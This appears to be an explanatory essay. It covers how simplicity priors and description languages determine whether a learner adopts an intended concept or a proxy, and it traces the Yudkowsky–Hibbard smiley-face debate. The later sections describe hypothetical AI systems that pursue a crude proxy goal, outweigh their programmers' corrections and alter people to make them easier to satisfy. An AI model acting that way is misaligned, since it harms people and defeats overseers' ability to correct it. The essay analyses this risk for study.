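# Simplicity, description language and the concepts a learner acquires: why a prior that favours short programs may prefer a proxy to the intended concept

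## How simplicity is measured, and why the measure depends on a language

Any finite set of examples fits many rules, so a learner, whether a person, a statistical method or a neural network, has to use something besides fit to choose among them. One long-standing criterion is simplicity. Philosophers call the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the observations Occam's razor, after the medieval friar William of Ockham. Statisticians and computer scientists build the same preference into their methods by penalising complicated hypotheses or giving simple ones a higher starting probability. All of these approaches require a way to tell which of two rules is simpler.

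Suppose some engineers want a program to recognise happy people. They label five thousand photographs "happy" or "not happy" and set a learning program to find a rule that reproduces the labels. In these photographs every happy person is smiling and nobody else is, so the rules "the person in this picture is happy" and "this picture contains a smiling face" both fit every label. The rule the engineers want the program to learn is the intended concept. A proxy is a different rule that agrees with the intended concept on most or all of the training data. Here the proxy is the smiling-face rule, which gives the wrong answer for someone forcing a smile at a funeral or a contented man reading with a straight face.

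Which of the two rules is simpler depends on the language they are written in. In English they are about equally short, and many people would call "happy person" the plainer idea. A programmer who had to write both from scratch, starting with the brightness of each pixel, would probably disagree. Upturned mouths have a characteristic shape that a modest program can look for, but to pick out happiness, the programmer would first have to define what a person is, what moods a person can be in and how those moods show.

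### Program length as a measure

A description language is the code or programming language in which a learner writes its hypotheses and measures their lengths. Theorists usually fix it by choosing a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, given a suitable interpreter. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K for short, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on the chosen machine. With U for the machine, p for a program and x for the object:

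K(x) = the smallest length(p) for which U(p) = x

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares two numbers, each a thousand digits long. The first is all 9s, so a short loop can print it, and its complexity is tiny compared with its length. The second has random digits, and its shortest program has to contain the digits themselves. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) extends the definition beyond strings to numbers, pairs of strings and computable functions, given a way to encode them. A concept such as "happy person" is one such function. Its program takes a case, here a photograph, and outputs yes or no. The concept's complexity is the length of the shortest program that gets every case right.

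Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Solomonoff was working on a theory of induction, Kolmogorov on measuring the information in a single object, and Chaitin on randomness.

No program can compute K for every object. Bédard (2025) proves this by contradiction in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. If such a program existed, a short search could use it to find the first string whose complexity exceeds some large number B, and that search would itself describe the string in fewer than B bits. The length of any program that produces an object is, however, an upper limit on its K. Aaronson, in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, adds that the definition is still useful because it turns loose intuitions about pattern and randomness into statements that people can prove.

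### Short sentences, short programs and quick rules

In everyday talk, "simple" covers several properties that are distinct under Kolmogorov complexity. The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is short, but, as Rathmanner and Hutter point out, it is not a complete description because it fits a vast number of numbers. "Make the person happy" is also short, and people understand it because they already know what a person is and roughly what happiness involves. The sentence itself contains hardly any of that knowledge, so a program for a machine that lacks the knowledge has to include it.

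Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run. Bédard imagines a sender who wants to transmit the first ten billion digits of π. The digits themselves take about 33 billion bits, even when packed as tightly as possible. The sender could instead transmit the instruction to work out 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …) to ten billion places, which fits on one line. But the receiver could never finish the computation in practice, because the error after N terms is about 1/N, and ten billion places would therefore require something like 10 to the power of ten billion terms.

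Other measures also count running time. The mathematician Leonid Levin proposed adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. By this measure, the slow series totals about 33 billion bits, roughly the same as sending the digits, while a slightly longer program with a faster formula has a lower total than either. Other rules are quick to use but enormously long, such as a table that lists the right answer for every possible photograph.

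### From length to probability

In the 1960s Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, turned program length into probability. The universal prior, in the form now standard, gives each hypothesis h a starting weight of

w(h) = 2^(−K(h))

so that every extra bit of program length halves the weight. A rule whose shortest program is ten bits longer than its rival's starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. There is a homely way to picture the formula. Feed a universal machine a string of coin flips, heads for 1 and tails for 0. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of n bits is 2 to the power of −n, and short programs therefore turn up far more often than long ones.

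To behave as probabilities, the weights must total at most one, but in Solomonoff's original scheme their sum is infinite. Bédard explains that some programs ignore whatever follows them, so adding arbitrary extra bits to such a program gives another valid program for the same output. There are 2^n ways to add n bits, and each resulting program has 2^(−n) of the original's weight, so every possible length of padding adds the original's full weight again. In the 1970s Levin and Chaitin repaired the scheme by admitting only self-delimiting programs, where no valid program is the beginning of another. Each program's weight is then the share of all possible coin-flip sequences that start with it. These shares never overlap, so they cannot total more than one. From here on, K refers to this repaired version.

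In the photographs example, the prior alone determines which of the two hypotheses the learner favours. A learner that follows Bayes's rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data. "Happy person" and "smiling face" both predict all five thousand labels, so the data multiply both weights by the same factor and the ratio between them doesn't change. Data compression gives the same result. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-part code for a dataset, made up of a model and then the data encoded with the model's help. If two rules fit the data equally well, the second part is the same length for both, so the rule with the shorter program gives the shorter code.

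Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, stresses that every way of measuring description length yields a probability distribution in which shorter descriptions are more probable. Choosing a description language therefore fixes the prior, and what counts as simple depends on that choice, just as what counts as probable depends on the choice of distribution.

### The invariance theorem

Solomonoff's 1964 paper already discusses how far his results depend on the exact machine. The standard reply to this difficulty is the invariance theorem, which states that any object's complexity on one universal machine differs from its complexity on another by at most a constant that depends only on the two machines. Hutter reports that many regard the theorem's statement and proof as the birth of the field.

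The proof needs only an interpreter, a program that makes one machine behave like another. Call the machines A and B, and write K_A(x) and K_B(x) for the complexity of an object x on each. Let c_AB be the length of an interpreter for B written in A. Now take the shortest program for x on machine B, which has length K_B(x), and put the interpreter in front of it. Machine A can run the combination. It starts the interpreter, the interpreter reads the rest and does what B would have done, and x comes out. The combination is therefore a program for x on machine A, with length K_B(x) + c_AB. The shortest program for x on A may be shorter than this, but it cannot be longer:

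K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c_AB

The same argument with the machines exchanged gives

K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c_BA

where c_BA is the length of an interpreter for A written in B. Neither constant depends on x, because a programmer can write both interpreters before anyone has said what x is.

The one condition is that machine A must accept B's program bit for bit behind the interpreter. Bédard describes a universal machine that fails this condition because it reads programs only in tally marks, so a 20-bit program would become more than a million strokes. No fixed constant covers an expansion like that. Theorists leave such machines aside, and ordinary programming languages don't have this problem. In Bédard's example, a single constant bounds the difference in shortest program length between LISP and Python for every string, though Bédard grants that the constant "may be large".

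### How far a ranking can move

The theorem's guarantee applies to one object at a time. It is weaker for comparisons, which a learner needs to make when choosing between an intended concept and a proxy.

Let x be the intended concept and y the proxy, and suppose that on machine A the intended concept is longer by g bits:

K_A(x) − K_A(y) = g

On machine B, the intended concept can be shorter than it was on A by at most c_AB, and the proxy can be longer than it was by at most c_BA. Putting both shifts together,

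K_B(x) − K_B(y) ≥ g − (c_AB + c_BA)

and the same reasoning limits how far the gap can grow. The difference in complexity between two concepts can thus change by up to c_AB + c_BA when the learner moves from one machine to the other. If g exceeds that sum, the proxy stays simpler on both machines. If g is smaller, the theorem leaves the order open.

An example with invented machines and numbers shows how much measured simplicity can depend on the language. Machine A has arithmetic, loops and little else, so every program has to build its concepts from those. Machine B is machine A plus a stored library of human concepts, such as "person" and "happy". The first bit of a program for B selects one of two modes. In one mode, B runs the rest as a program for A. In the other, it looks up entries in the library and combines them.

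| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Intended concept, "happy person" | 50,000 bits | 20 bits |
| Proxy, a smile detector | 2,000 bits | 2,001 bits |

On B, the intended concept needs only 20 bits, to select the library and name the right entries. The library doesn't shorten the smile detector in this example, so its program on B is the one from A with the mode bit in front. That bit makes B behave like A, so c_BA is 1. An interpreter for B written in A has to contain the library, and its length, c_AB, is 49,980 bits.

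Both inequalities hold with equality. The bound for "happy person" on A is 20 + 49,980 = 50,000 bits, and the bound for the smile detector on B is 2,000 + 1 = 2,001 bits. Yet the proxy is simpler by 48,000 bits on A, while the intended concept is simpler by 1,981 bits on B. This shift of 49,981 bits is the largest the theorem allows with these constants. If "happy person" had taken 60,000 bits on A, with the same two constants, the proxy would have led by 58,000 bits there and would have stayed simpler on B, where the intended concept would have needed at least 10,020 bits.

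The example is simpler than any real case, because it assumes that the shortest way to express "happy person" on A is to write out the entire library. A realistic library would contain much that is unrelated to happiness, so the interpreter would be longer than the program for any single entry, and the guarantee about rankings would be even looser.

A learner can get the benefit of a library without a new machine. The conditional complexity K(x given y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when y is already available. If machine A receives the library as an extra input, the complexity of "happy person" given the library falls to roughly what it was on B. The extra input never raises the complexity of a concept by much, because a program can ignore it. Rathmanner and Hutter recommend conditional complexity as one way to add background knowledge to Solomonoff's scheme, because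 it moves prior weight towards hypotheses that the knowledge makes easy to express. The ranking of concepts is therefore largely the same whether the human vocabulary is built into the machine or is part of what the learner already knows.

Some readers will object that machine B cheats, and the objection has some merit. Rathmanner and Hutter note that for any string, however complex, somebody could design a universal machine on which its complexity is 1, by building the string in. They set such machines aside as pathological, but concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of a "natural" one. Elmoznino and colleagues call the worry about language "often overblown", arguing that reasonable languages have no primitives made for one particular object and that the constants between them are fairly small. Machine B doesn't fully fit either description, because its library would serve for thousands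 of concepts rather than a single string, but the constant is not small. Whether any language has a better claim than the others is a separate dispute.

### When "only a constant" is harmless

Textbooks tend to ignore the constant, and they are right to for their usual purpose. Sterkenburg distinguishes two situations. In the first, someone fixes two machines and then studies an ever longer sequence of data. The difference between the two complexities never exceeds the constant, so the difference per symbol shrinks towards zero. With the constants of the example, it is at most about 0.05 bits per symbol for a sequence of a million symbols, and 0.00005 for a billion. In the second, someone fixes a particular sequence and then asks how complex it is on different machines. Here the difference between two machines can be, in Sterkenburg's words, "literally anything", and so can the ratio between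 the probabilities they assign to the sequence.

A concept is a fixed object of this kind. The description of "happy person" does not get longer as more photographs are added, so the constant does not shrink relative to the description's length.

The constant also matters for how soon a learner does well. Sterkenburg proves a bound on the loss of a learner that mixes many hypotheses according to their weights. Loss is measured in bits, and a prediction adds one bit if the learner gave even odds and none if it was certain and correct. Over a whole sequence, the learner's loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in the mixture by at most the negative logarithm of that hypothesis's starting weight, which under the universal prior is the hypothesis's complexity. On machine B, the learner therefore loses at most 20 bits more than if it had used "happy person" from the outset. On machine A, the bound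 is 50,000 bits. A learner that gives even odds on each of 5,000 yes-or-no labels loses only 5,000 bits, so on A the bound guarantees nothing useful for the intended concept at this scale, though it would be informative after ten million photographs.

More data will not always lead the learner to the intended concept. Rathmanner and Hutter write that the choice of machine is a problem only for short sequences, because the predicted continuation stops depending on it as the sequence lengthens. Sterkenburg is more guarded: predictors based on different machines need not converge with each other on every sequence, although each converges on the true probabilities, with probability one, when a computable process generates the data. That guarantee covers only predictions of the next item in the same stream. If the stream consists of photographs in which happy people smile and nobody else does,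 a smile detector predicts every label correctly, so a learner that has settled on it satisfies the guarantee. Another million such photographs would not change the odds between the smile detector and the rule that identifies happy people, because those odds depend only on the description language. They are 2^48,000 to one for the smile detector on machine A and 2^1,981 to one for the happy-person rule on machine B.

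## Why "happy" and "person" feel simple to people

People resemble machine B, which has the stored library. They have concepts such as "person" and "happy" long before anyone shows them labelled photographs, and they use these concepts with so little effort that they easily mistake a short explanation for a simple one. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Occam's Razor*, compares two explanations of lightning to show how large this mistake can be.

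One explanation of lightning is that a powerful being, Thor, was angry and threw a bolt from the sky. Any listener understands this at once. Another is Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism. To explain them to a Viking, a physicist would first have to teach the idea of mathematics, then calculus. The order of difficulty is reversed for a programmer. A basic simulation of Maxwell's equations takes a few pages of code, but Thor is an intelligent being with emotions, so a program that simulates him has to do much of what a human brain does. Chatbots can now play an angry god convincingly, but they need billions of stored numbers.

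Yudkowsky argues that the word "anger" only has to point to something the listener already has, because speaker and listener both have brains that produce anger. Nobody is born with an equivalent for calculus. An alien with no sense of humour would struggle to understand why a comedy sketch is funny, much as a Viking would struggle to understand calculus.

The Thor comparison is more extreme than the one between "happy person" and a smile detector. If thunder happens because Thor gets angry and acts on it, a program that explains thunder has to simulate a mind. A rule for sorting photographs only has to recognise happiness, which may take a much shorter program than simulating it.

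A short word can also make an explanation seem simpler than it is. The novelist Robert Heinlein joked that the simplest explanation of anything is that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. Yudkowsky shortens this accusation to a made-up word, "Fnord". The explanation is now one word long, but it is no simpler, because the listener first has to learn what "Fnord" means.

The explanation "a witch did it" has a second fault, which is that it doesn't shorten the description of the data. Suppose you want to tell a friend that you saw the sequence 0101… for a thousand digits. You could say "repeat 01 five hundred times", and your friend could reconstruct the whole sequence. If you said "a witch did it", you would still have to read out the digits, because a witch could have produced any sequence. One reader objected that a witch would favour simple patterns. The reply was that you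 would then have to send a rule for the pattern along with the accusation, and the rule would be enough by itself. "Happy person" has only the first fault, because it does predict the labels on the photographs.

### How a concept gets a short mental code

In *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction*, Armstrong (2021) gives what he calls a "simplified tale" of why people store some concepts and not others. People keep the distinctions they need and can act on. A cook must not confuse a boning knife with a filleting knife, and a prisoner must not confuse two rival gangs, but everyone else can get by with "kitchen knives" and "prison gangs". It matters a great deal that the sun doesn't swell into a red giant tomorrow, but most people need no concept of a red giant because nobody could do anything about it.

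Next, the features people need often become quick to recall. Armstrong compares this to optimal coding in the information theory of Claude Shannon, where common symbols get short codes and rare symbols get long ones. For a symbol that occurs with frequency f, the ideal length is

length = −log₂(f)

An efficient code gives one bit to a symbol that makes up half of all messages and ten bits to a symbol that appears once in 1,024. In the mental version, ease of recall takes the place of code length, and features that often occur together also become easy to recall together.

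People then use these features as a description language. When they meet something new, they describe it with the features they have, usually by analogy, and add caveats where the analogy fails. Stranger situations need longer descriptions. If someone meets the same strange situation often enough, forming a new feature for it becomes worthwhile.

Like any description language, these features imply a prior. Under Solomonoff's rule, a feature with a code of −log₂(f) bits gets a weight of f, so the prior reflects how often the person has needed each feature. Suppose, with invented frequencies, that a Viking farmer needs "someone" in one thought out of 16, "angry" in one out of 64 and "throws" in one out of 256. The codes take 4, 6 and 8 bits, so "someone angry threw it" takes 18. The farmer has no code for "electric charge" and would need a much longer description to build it from other features,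 so an explanation that uses Thor gets a much higher prior than one that uses electric charge.

But the farmer observed those frequencies in people, which is no reason to expect them in thunderstorms. Armstrong adds that humans have innate linguistic and social concepts. These probably evolved because they are very useful for dealing with other humans, but that is no reason to trust them on other subjects. A fully rational person could work this out and conclude that Maxwell's equations are simpler than Thor.

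Armstrong offers no data for this account, though others have arrived at similar ideas. Dessalles (2008), in *Conceptual Complexity*, defines the complexity of a concept for a particular observer in a particular context. If the observer's concepts form a list with the most familiar first, a concept's complexity is roughly the logarithm of its position. The thousandth concept takes about 10 bits and the millionth about 20. For most people the giant panda is therefore simpler than the Arabian babbler, a bird few have heard of, though for someone who studies babblers the order may well be reversed. The logarithm measures only the bits needed to find the concept in the list. It doesn't count the information stored there, which a learner without the list would have to supply.

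*Occam's Razor, Complexity of Verbal Descriptions, and Core Concepts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the same idea with a thought experiment about a shipwreck. "A storm sank it" is short because storms are common enough to have a name. If green, three-horned sea-dragons were common and storms almost unknown, people might call the dragons "blicks", and "a blick sank it" would be the short explanation. The post also mentions the linguist Morris Swadesh's list of core vocabulary, which contains concepts that practically every language has a word for. One commenter pointed out that the list includes "good" and "because", which would be among the hardest to define for a machine.

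### Experiments on human concept learning

Psychologists have tested whether people find concepts with longer descriptions harder to learn. *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) used Boolean concepts, which combine yes-or-no features with "and", "or" and "not". A concept's Boolean complexity is the number of times features appear in its shortest formula. "Large and dark, or large and light" reduces to "large", so its complexity is 1. "Large and dark, or small and light" cannot be shortened, so its complexity is 4.

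The 215 participants learned to recognise invented species of amoeba, whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. For each species, they had 10 to 20 seconds to study a screen showing every possible amoeba, sorted into examples and non-examples. They then classified the amoebas from memory, one at a time. The species covered all 41 types of concept with three or four features and two to four members in the smaller of the two groups.

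Accuracy fell as the shortest formula grew. People also did better when the smaller group was labelled as examples, and the two effects together explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Boolean complexity also accounted for a 1961 result that had long lacked a simple explanation. Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins had found that, of six types of concept, one was easiest, one was second, three were about equal and one was hardest. The shortest formulas for the six types, in that order, have lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10.

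In a later review, *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* (2003), Feldman took such results as evidence that people extract a compact rule from examples rather than just storing them. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the amoeba result important but asked how far it would extend beyond Boolean concepts. Feldman's *Simplicity and complexity of probabilistically defined concepts* (2026) reports a similar effect for concepts with fuzzy boundaries and continuous features. People can approximately recover the simple concepts in that study from fewer features, while the complex ones require features in combination.

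Feldman concluded from the amoebas that difficulty reflects "intrinsic mathematical complexity" and not a human quirk, which goes further than the data. In Feldman's formulas, "has two nuclei" adds as much complexity as "is dark", because the participants could already see nuclei and count them. A program that starts from pixels would have to find the nuclei first. Complexity also depends on which connectives the language has. *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of "red or square, but not both". With "and", "or" and "not", its formula needs five connectives, while plain "red or square" needs one. If the language also has a single connective for "one or the other but not both", each formula needs only one, and neither concept is simpler.

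They realised they could use this dependence to find out which connectives people think with, since each candidate language predicts a different pattern of learning. They recruited 1,596 people online to learn 108 concepts, ranging from "circle" to "same shape as a blue object". Participants had to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. For each of 25 sets of up to five coloured shapes, they said which shapes were wudsy and then saw the right answers. The researchers then modelled a learner that weighs a rule's fit to the examples against its length in a given language. They fitted the model to responses on one series of sets and tested it on another. The table shows some of the results for the Boolean concepts. Scores nearer zero are better.

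| Model | Score on the new series | Variation in responses explained |
|---|---|---|
| "and", "or", "not", "if … then", "if and only if" | −16,297 | 88% |
| "and", "or", "not" | −16,427 | 87% |
| "not both" only | −16,816 | 84% |
| Five connectives, no preference for short rules | −19,122 | 77% |
| No rules, only similarity to earlier examples | −23,634 | 55% |

The most relevant comparison is with the language whose only connective is "not both". It can express every concept that the five-connective language can, though often at greater length. For example, "A or B" needs "not both" three times. The two languages therefore differ only in which concepts are short, and people's errors fit the five-connective language significantly better. The data could not statistically distinguish the five-connective language from the one with just "and", "or" and "not".

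Predictions across all 108 concepts improved when Piantadosi and colleagues added "there is an object that" and "every object" to the language. They got worse when the language could also generalise over properties, as in "there is a colour that every object has". Kemp (2009) had found that people generalise over objects more readily than over properties.

These experiments are good evidence that people have a description language with particular contents, and that it affects what they find easy to learn. They are much weaker evidence about "happy" or "person", since participants didn't have to learn either concept. Piantadosi and colleagues also studied only adults, and note that adults may have learned some of their basic operations earlier and now use each as a unit.

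### What evolution and infancy contribute

*In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) argues that formal simplicity is a poor guide to what people and animals find easy, and that ease depends on the mechanisms they have evolved. It is a reply to some psychologists' proposal that simplicity is a general principle of the mind, which Chater and Vitányi defend in *Simplicity* (2003). Animals quickly learn to associate a taste with later sickness, or a light with pain, but find it very hard, or impossible, to associate a taste with pain or a light with sickness. Formally, all four are the same kind of association between two events. People also notice more easily that a figure is symmetrical than that it consists of two identical shapes side by side, although symmetry needs the extra step of flipping one half.

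These cases conflict less with the amoeba experiments than Endress suggests. Feldman compared rules written in one set of features and found that the longer rules were harder. Endress compares performance across different features and tasks, for which there is no agreed language to measure the length of a rule. Saying that an animal's language has a short code for taste and sickness together explains nothing if the only evidence for the code is that the animal learns the link easily. Piantadosi and colleagues avoid this circular reasoning by testing each language on responses they had not used to fit it.

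Endress also gives a reason to doubt the feeling of simplicity. People tend to judge a statement less true when the text is hard to read, so they may also prefer an explanation merely because it is easy to process. In one experiment, participants used the number of spots on an animal's back to decide which of two invented species it belonged to. The more spot counts a species could have (one, four or a hundred), the less willing they were to choose it. A Bayesian learner would do the same, because a species with a hundred possible counts gives each one little probability. But Endress points out that a hundred possibilities are also hard to hold in mind, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

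Studies of infants give some idea of what evolution supplies. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, moved simple patterns in front of forty newborns with a median age of nine minutes. The babies followed a face with their eyes and heads more than scrambled versions of it or a blank. Many researchers doubted the result until Johnson and colleagues repeated it in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* (1991). Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, proposed that babies are born with some information about the structure of faces, and that a separate learning process influences where they look from about two months of age.

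The inborn part may be very crude. A pattern of three dark patches, two above one, is enough to attract newborns, and according to the review *Face detection mechanisms*, it also attracts newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face. Some researchers think newborns like any pattern with more in the upper half, whether or not it looks like a face, which *Face Processing in Early Development* calls the top-heavy hypothesis. On either view, babies start with something much more like the smile detector than like the concept "person".

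More of the adult concept appears over the following months. *Early Attention to Animacy* reports that nine-week-old infants smile and make sounds at a person more than at a doll. At six months, infants seem to understand that people have goals. *Twelve-Month-Olds' Understanding of Intention Transfer through Communication* summarises an experiment by Amanda Woodward in which infants repeatedly watched someone reach for one of two objects. The objects then swapped places, and the infants looked longer when the person reached for the other object, apparently surprised at the change of goal.

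Researchers still disagree about how much of this is inborn. Some think that infants have a dedicated mechanism for recognising living things. *I like the way you move* explains the alternative view that infants respond to a few general motion cues and learn the rest. Claims about richer social concepts are also in doubt. A well-known 2007 study found that infants preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who hindered it, but *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a large replication across many laboratories, found evidence against the preference in that set-up. An adult's ready-made concept of a person therefore probably combines a few inherited cues with a great deal of learning, in proportions that nobody has measured.

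### What felt simplicity can tell us about another learner

If "happy person" feels simple because the human mind has a short code for it, then the concept has low conditional complexity given a human mind. We can't infer from this how long its code would be for a learner with different concepts, just as we couldn't infer its length on machine A from its length on machine B.

Real learners do differ in this way. Endress cites experiments in which adults learned patterns of repetition from vowels but failed to notice the same patterns in consonants, while rats learned both equally well. In a classic film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, a few moving shapes seem alive to adults, and *Newborns’ sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception* describes this impression as fast and automatic. Even chimpanzees, our closest relatives, seem to need more than moving shapes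 to perceive agency, judging by the title of a 2026 paper, *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes*.

"Happy person" need not have a long description for every non-human learner, either. The fact that the concept feels simple to people is no evidence either way. Programmers' experience separately supports Yudkowsky's claim that a mind takes more code than Maxwell's equations, and that claim applies to a language with no built-in model of minds. A learner that has already modelled people for some other purpose could reuse that model to describe "happy person" more briefly.

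A rival explanation is that such concepts feel simple because they pick out real regularities. Several of Endress's own examples fit this. An animal's sickness usually does come from something it ate, and pain usually does have an external cause. In the illusion where arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, the line that looks longer has the kind of ends that go with longer lines in natural scenes. In these cases evolution seems to have favoured whatever made good predictions. The shared response to faces in babies, chicks and tortoises is weaker evidence, because all three may have inherited it from a common ancestor rather than evolved it independently.

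Armstrong's account is compatible with this explanation, since when people need a concept often, it is partly because the concept predicts things they care about. The two differ on how much of the need comes from the world and how much from the creature. Storms sink ships no matter who is watching, while the distinction between a boning knife and a filleting knife matters mainly to people who work with them. The need for "happy" comes partly from each. Someone who can tell that a friend is happy can predict what the friend will say, whether an invitation will be welcome and how the evening is likely to go. A learner that only has to label the engineers' photographs has no use for those predictions.

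## The case that a simplicity prior favours the proxy

The engineers' photographs leave the choice between "happy person" and "smiling face" to the learner's prior. Some writers on AI safety argue that this usually happens when people try to teach a machine what they want, and that a prior favouring short programs will then pick the wrong rule. Their argument has four premises:

1. Human concepts such as "happy person" need long programs in a description language that has no human notions built in.
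2. Much shorter rules agree with these concepts on ordinary examples, which are nearly all that people have available for training.
3. A learner with a simplicity prior therefore starts with strong odds on one of the shorter rules, and ordinary examples don't change those odds.
4. The two rules disagree about unusual cases, and a powerful system will meet such cases or create them.

If all four are true, the system will do well in training and then follow the proxy when something unusual comes up.

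*Are Magical Categories Relatively Simple*, a 2012 LessWrong post, states that a learner that measures simplicity by program length would rank "the expression of a happy person" as a more complex definition of a smile than "whatever passes the smiley-face recogniser". The post uses "magical category" for any concept that has high Kolmogorov complexity but seems simple to people. It expresses the hope that the right conditions could give a computer the human bias towards such concepts.

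### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

The smiles come from a long dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard thought that laws like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics would be too ambiguous to control machines more intelligent than people. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed giving them emotions instead. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. He already saw that badly chosen values could be dangerous, and warned that a machine told to maximise average happiness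 might cause the deaths of unhappy people.

Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine just as well as happy people, and that the machine would seem to work until it could make them. Hibbard (2003) quotes the message in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Later versions of the objection replaced the mannequins with smiley faces. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, for example, describes an AI trained to make humans smile that covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The mannequins were a fairer reply to Hibbard, because a drawing of a face has no voice or body language.

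In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that quoted the 2001 column and asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with molecular smiley faces. In the email thread *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that tiny pictures would certainly not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that the scenario contradicts itself because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to distinguish a smiley face from a human one.

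Yudkowsky replied in the same thread that the machine could tell them apart, since any program can check whether two images have the same pixels. But nothing in an image determines whether the machine counts it as a positive example. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* illustrates this with a toy dataset. The positive examples are three smiles, and the negative ones are frowns, cats, a boat and a car. Later the machine comes across a fourth smile, two galaxies and two molecular smiley faces. A rule that accepts the smiley faces and a rule that rejects them can both fit all the training labels. Which one the machine uses depends on how it generalises, and more computing power doesn't change that.

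The essay also retells a story about the US Army that Yudkowsky says may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The second hundred photographs had the same flaw, so testing on them did not expose the mistake.

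*Magical Categories* shows that the labels leave the choice of rule open and that a learner's inductive bias may not match what its makers had in mind, but it doesn't establish all four premises. These two points give no reason to expect the learner to pick out smiley faces rather than follow some other rule, or even the right one. Predicting that it will err towards something crude also requires the claim about program length that the 2012 post makes explicit.

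Hibbard had a better reply than the charge of contradiction. He pointed out that people broadly agree about what is human and what is happy, and argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as they do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. He had already revised his proposal along these lines in 2004, so that the machine would keep learning from people instead of having its recogniser fixed in advance. This is an improvement because people can correct mistakes as they appear.

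Yudkowsky (2006), also in *Two draft papers*, doubted that the corrections would come in time. At first the machine can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody tells it that they don't count. Once it can, it makes enough of them to outweigh any frowns from its programmers. His argument assumes that the machine is already beyond correction when it first becomes able to make such things. If its abilities grew slowly, people would see some early attempts and could label them.

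By 2012 the dispute had moved to whether a machine that could learn human values would be motivated to do so. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard maintained that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser agreed, but said that the ability didn't imply the motivation. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) then conceded a separate flaw in his proposal, that the machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He considered the smiley-face argument moot after that.

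In a May 2024 note at the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky makes the same distinction as Muehlhauser. He complains that people were citing the essay as a prediction that machines would struggle to understand human values, and says its claim is about the complexity of what developers must get a superintelligence to want.

This distinction resolves the alleged contradiction, but it also reveals a weakness in premise 3. A machine that already had a good model of people could reuse it to describe "happy person" briefly, and the proxy might then have no advantage. The proxy's advantage therefore depends largely on whether a system acquires its goals before or after it learns about people. In Hibbard's 2001 proposal, the recogniser comes first, from "relatively simple machines", which is the order that most favours the proxy.

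### What the complexity of value thesis claims

Happiness is only one of the things people want, and the complexity of value thesis extends premise 1 to all of them. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an AI that does the right things "without further looking at humans". Such an AI can't take in more data from human advice, so its preferences have to be complete when it is built. The thesis is that those preferences would have to contain a large amount of information, measured by Kolmogorov complexity.

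The qualification narrows the thesis considerably. In a comment below the entry, its author explains that the thesis rules out simple goals written directly into the machine, but not "meta" solutions, such as an AI that notices ambiguities in its labelled data and asks about them, or one that models what people want. The thesis covers Hibbard's 2001 machine, which has a fixed recogniser, but the 2004 version keeps learning from people and so falls at least partly outside it.

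Arbital breaks the thesis into three claims. One is that human values consist of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. Suppose a programmer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation and several labelled datasets, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. The programmer has to explain that friendships should be real, and then what makes a friendship good. None of the programmer's explanations follows from the earlier ones.

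The next claim is that no short instruction picks out the same outcomes. Arbital supports this with a counting argument. There are far fewer short strings than long ones, so hardly any 1,000-byte string has a description even ten bytes shorter. This is weak evidence about human values, because they came from evolution and culture, not from a random draw from a list of strings, and a fairly simple process can have complicated results. Arbital acknowledges that there is no general proof, and relies partly on the failure of past attempts to reduce all value to one thing, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction to pleasure.

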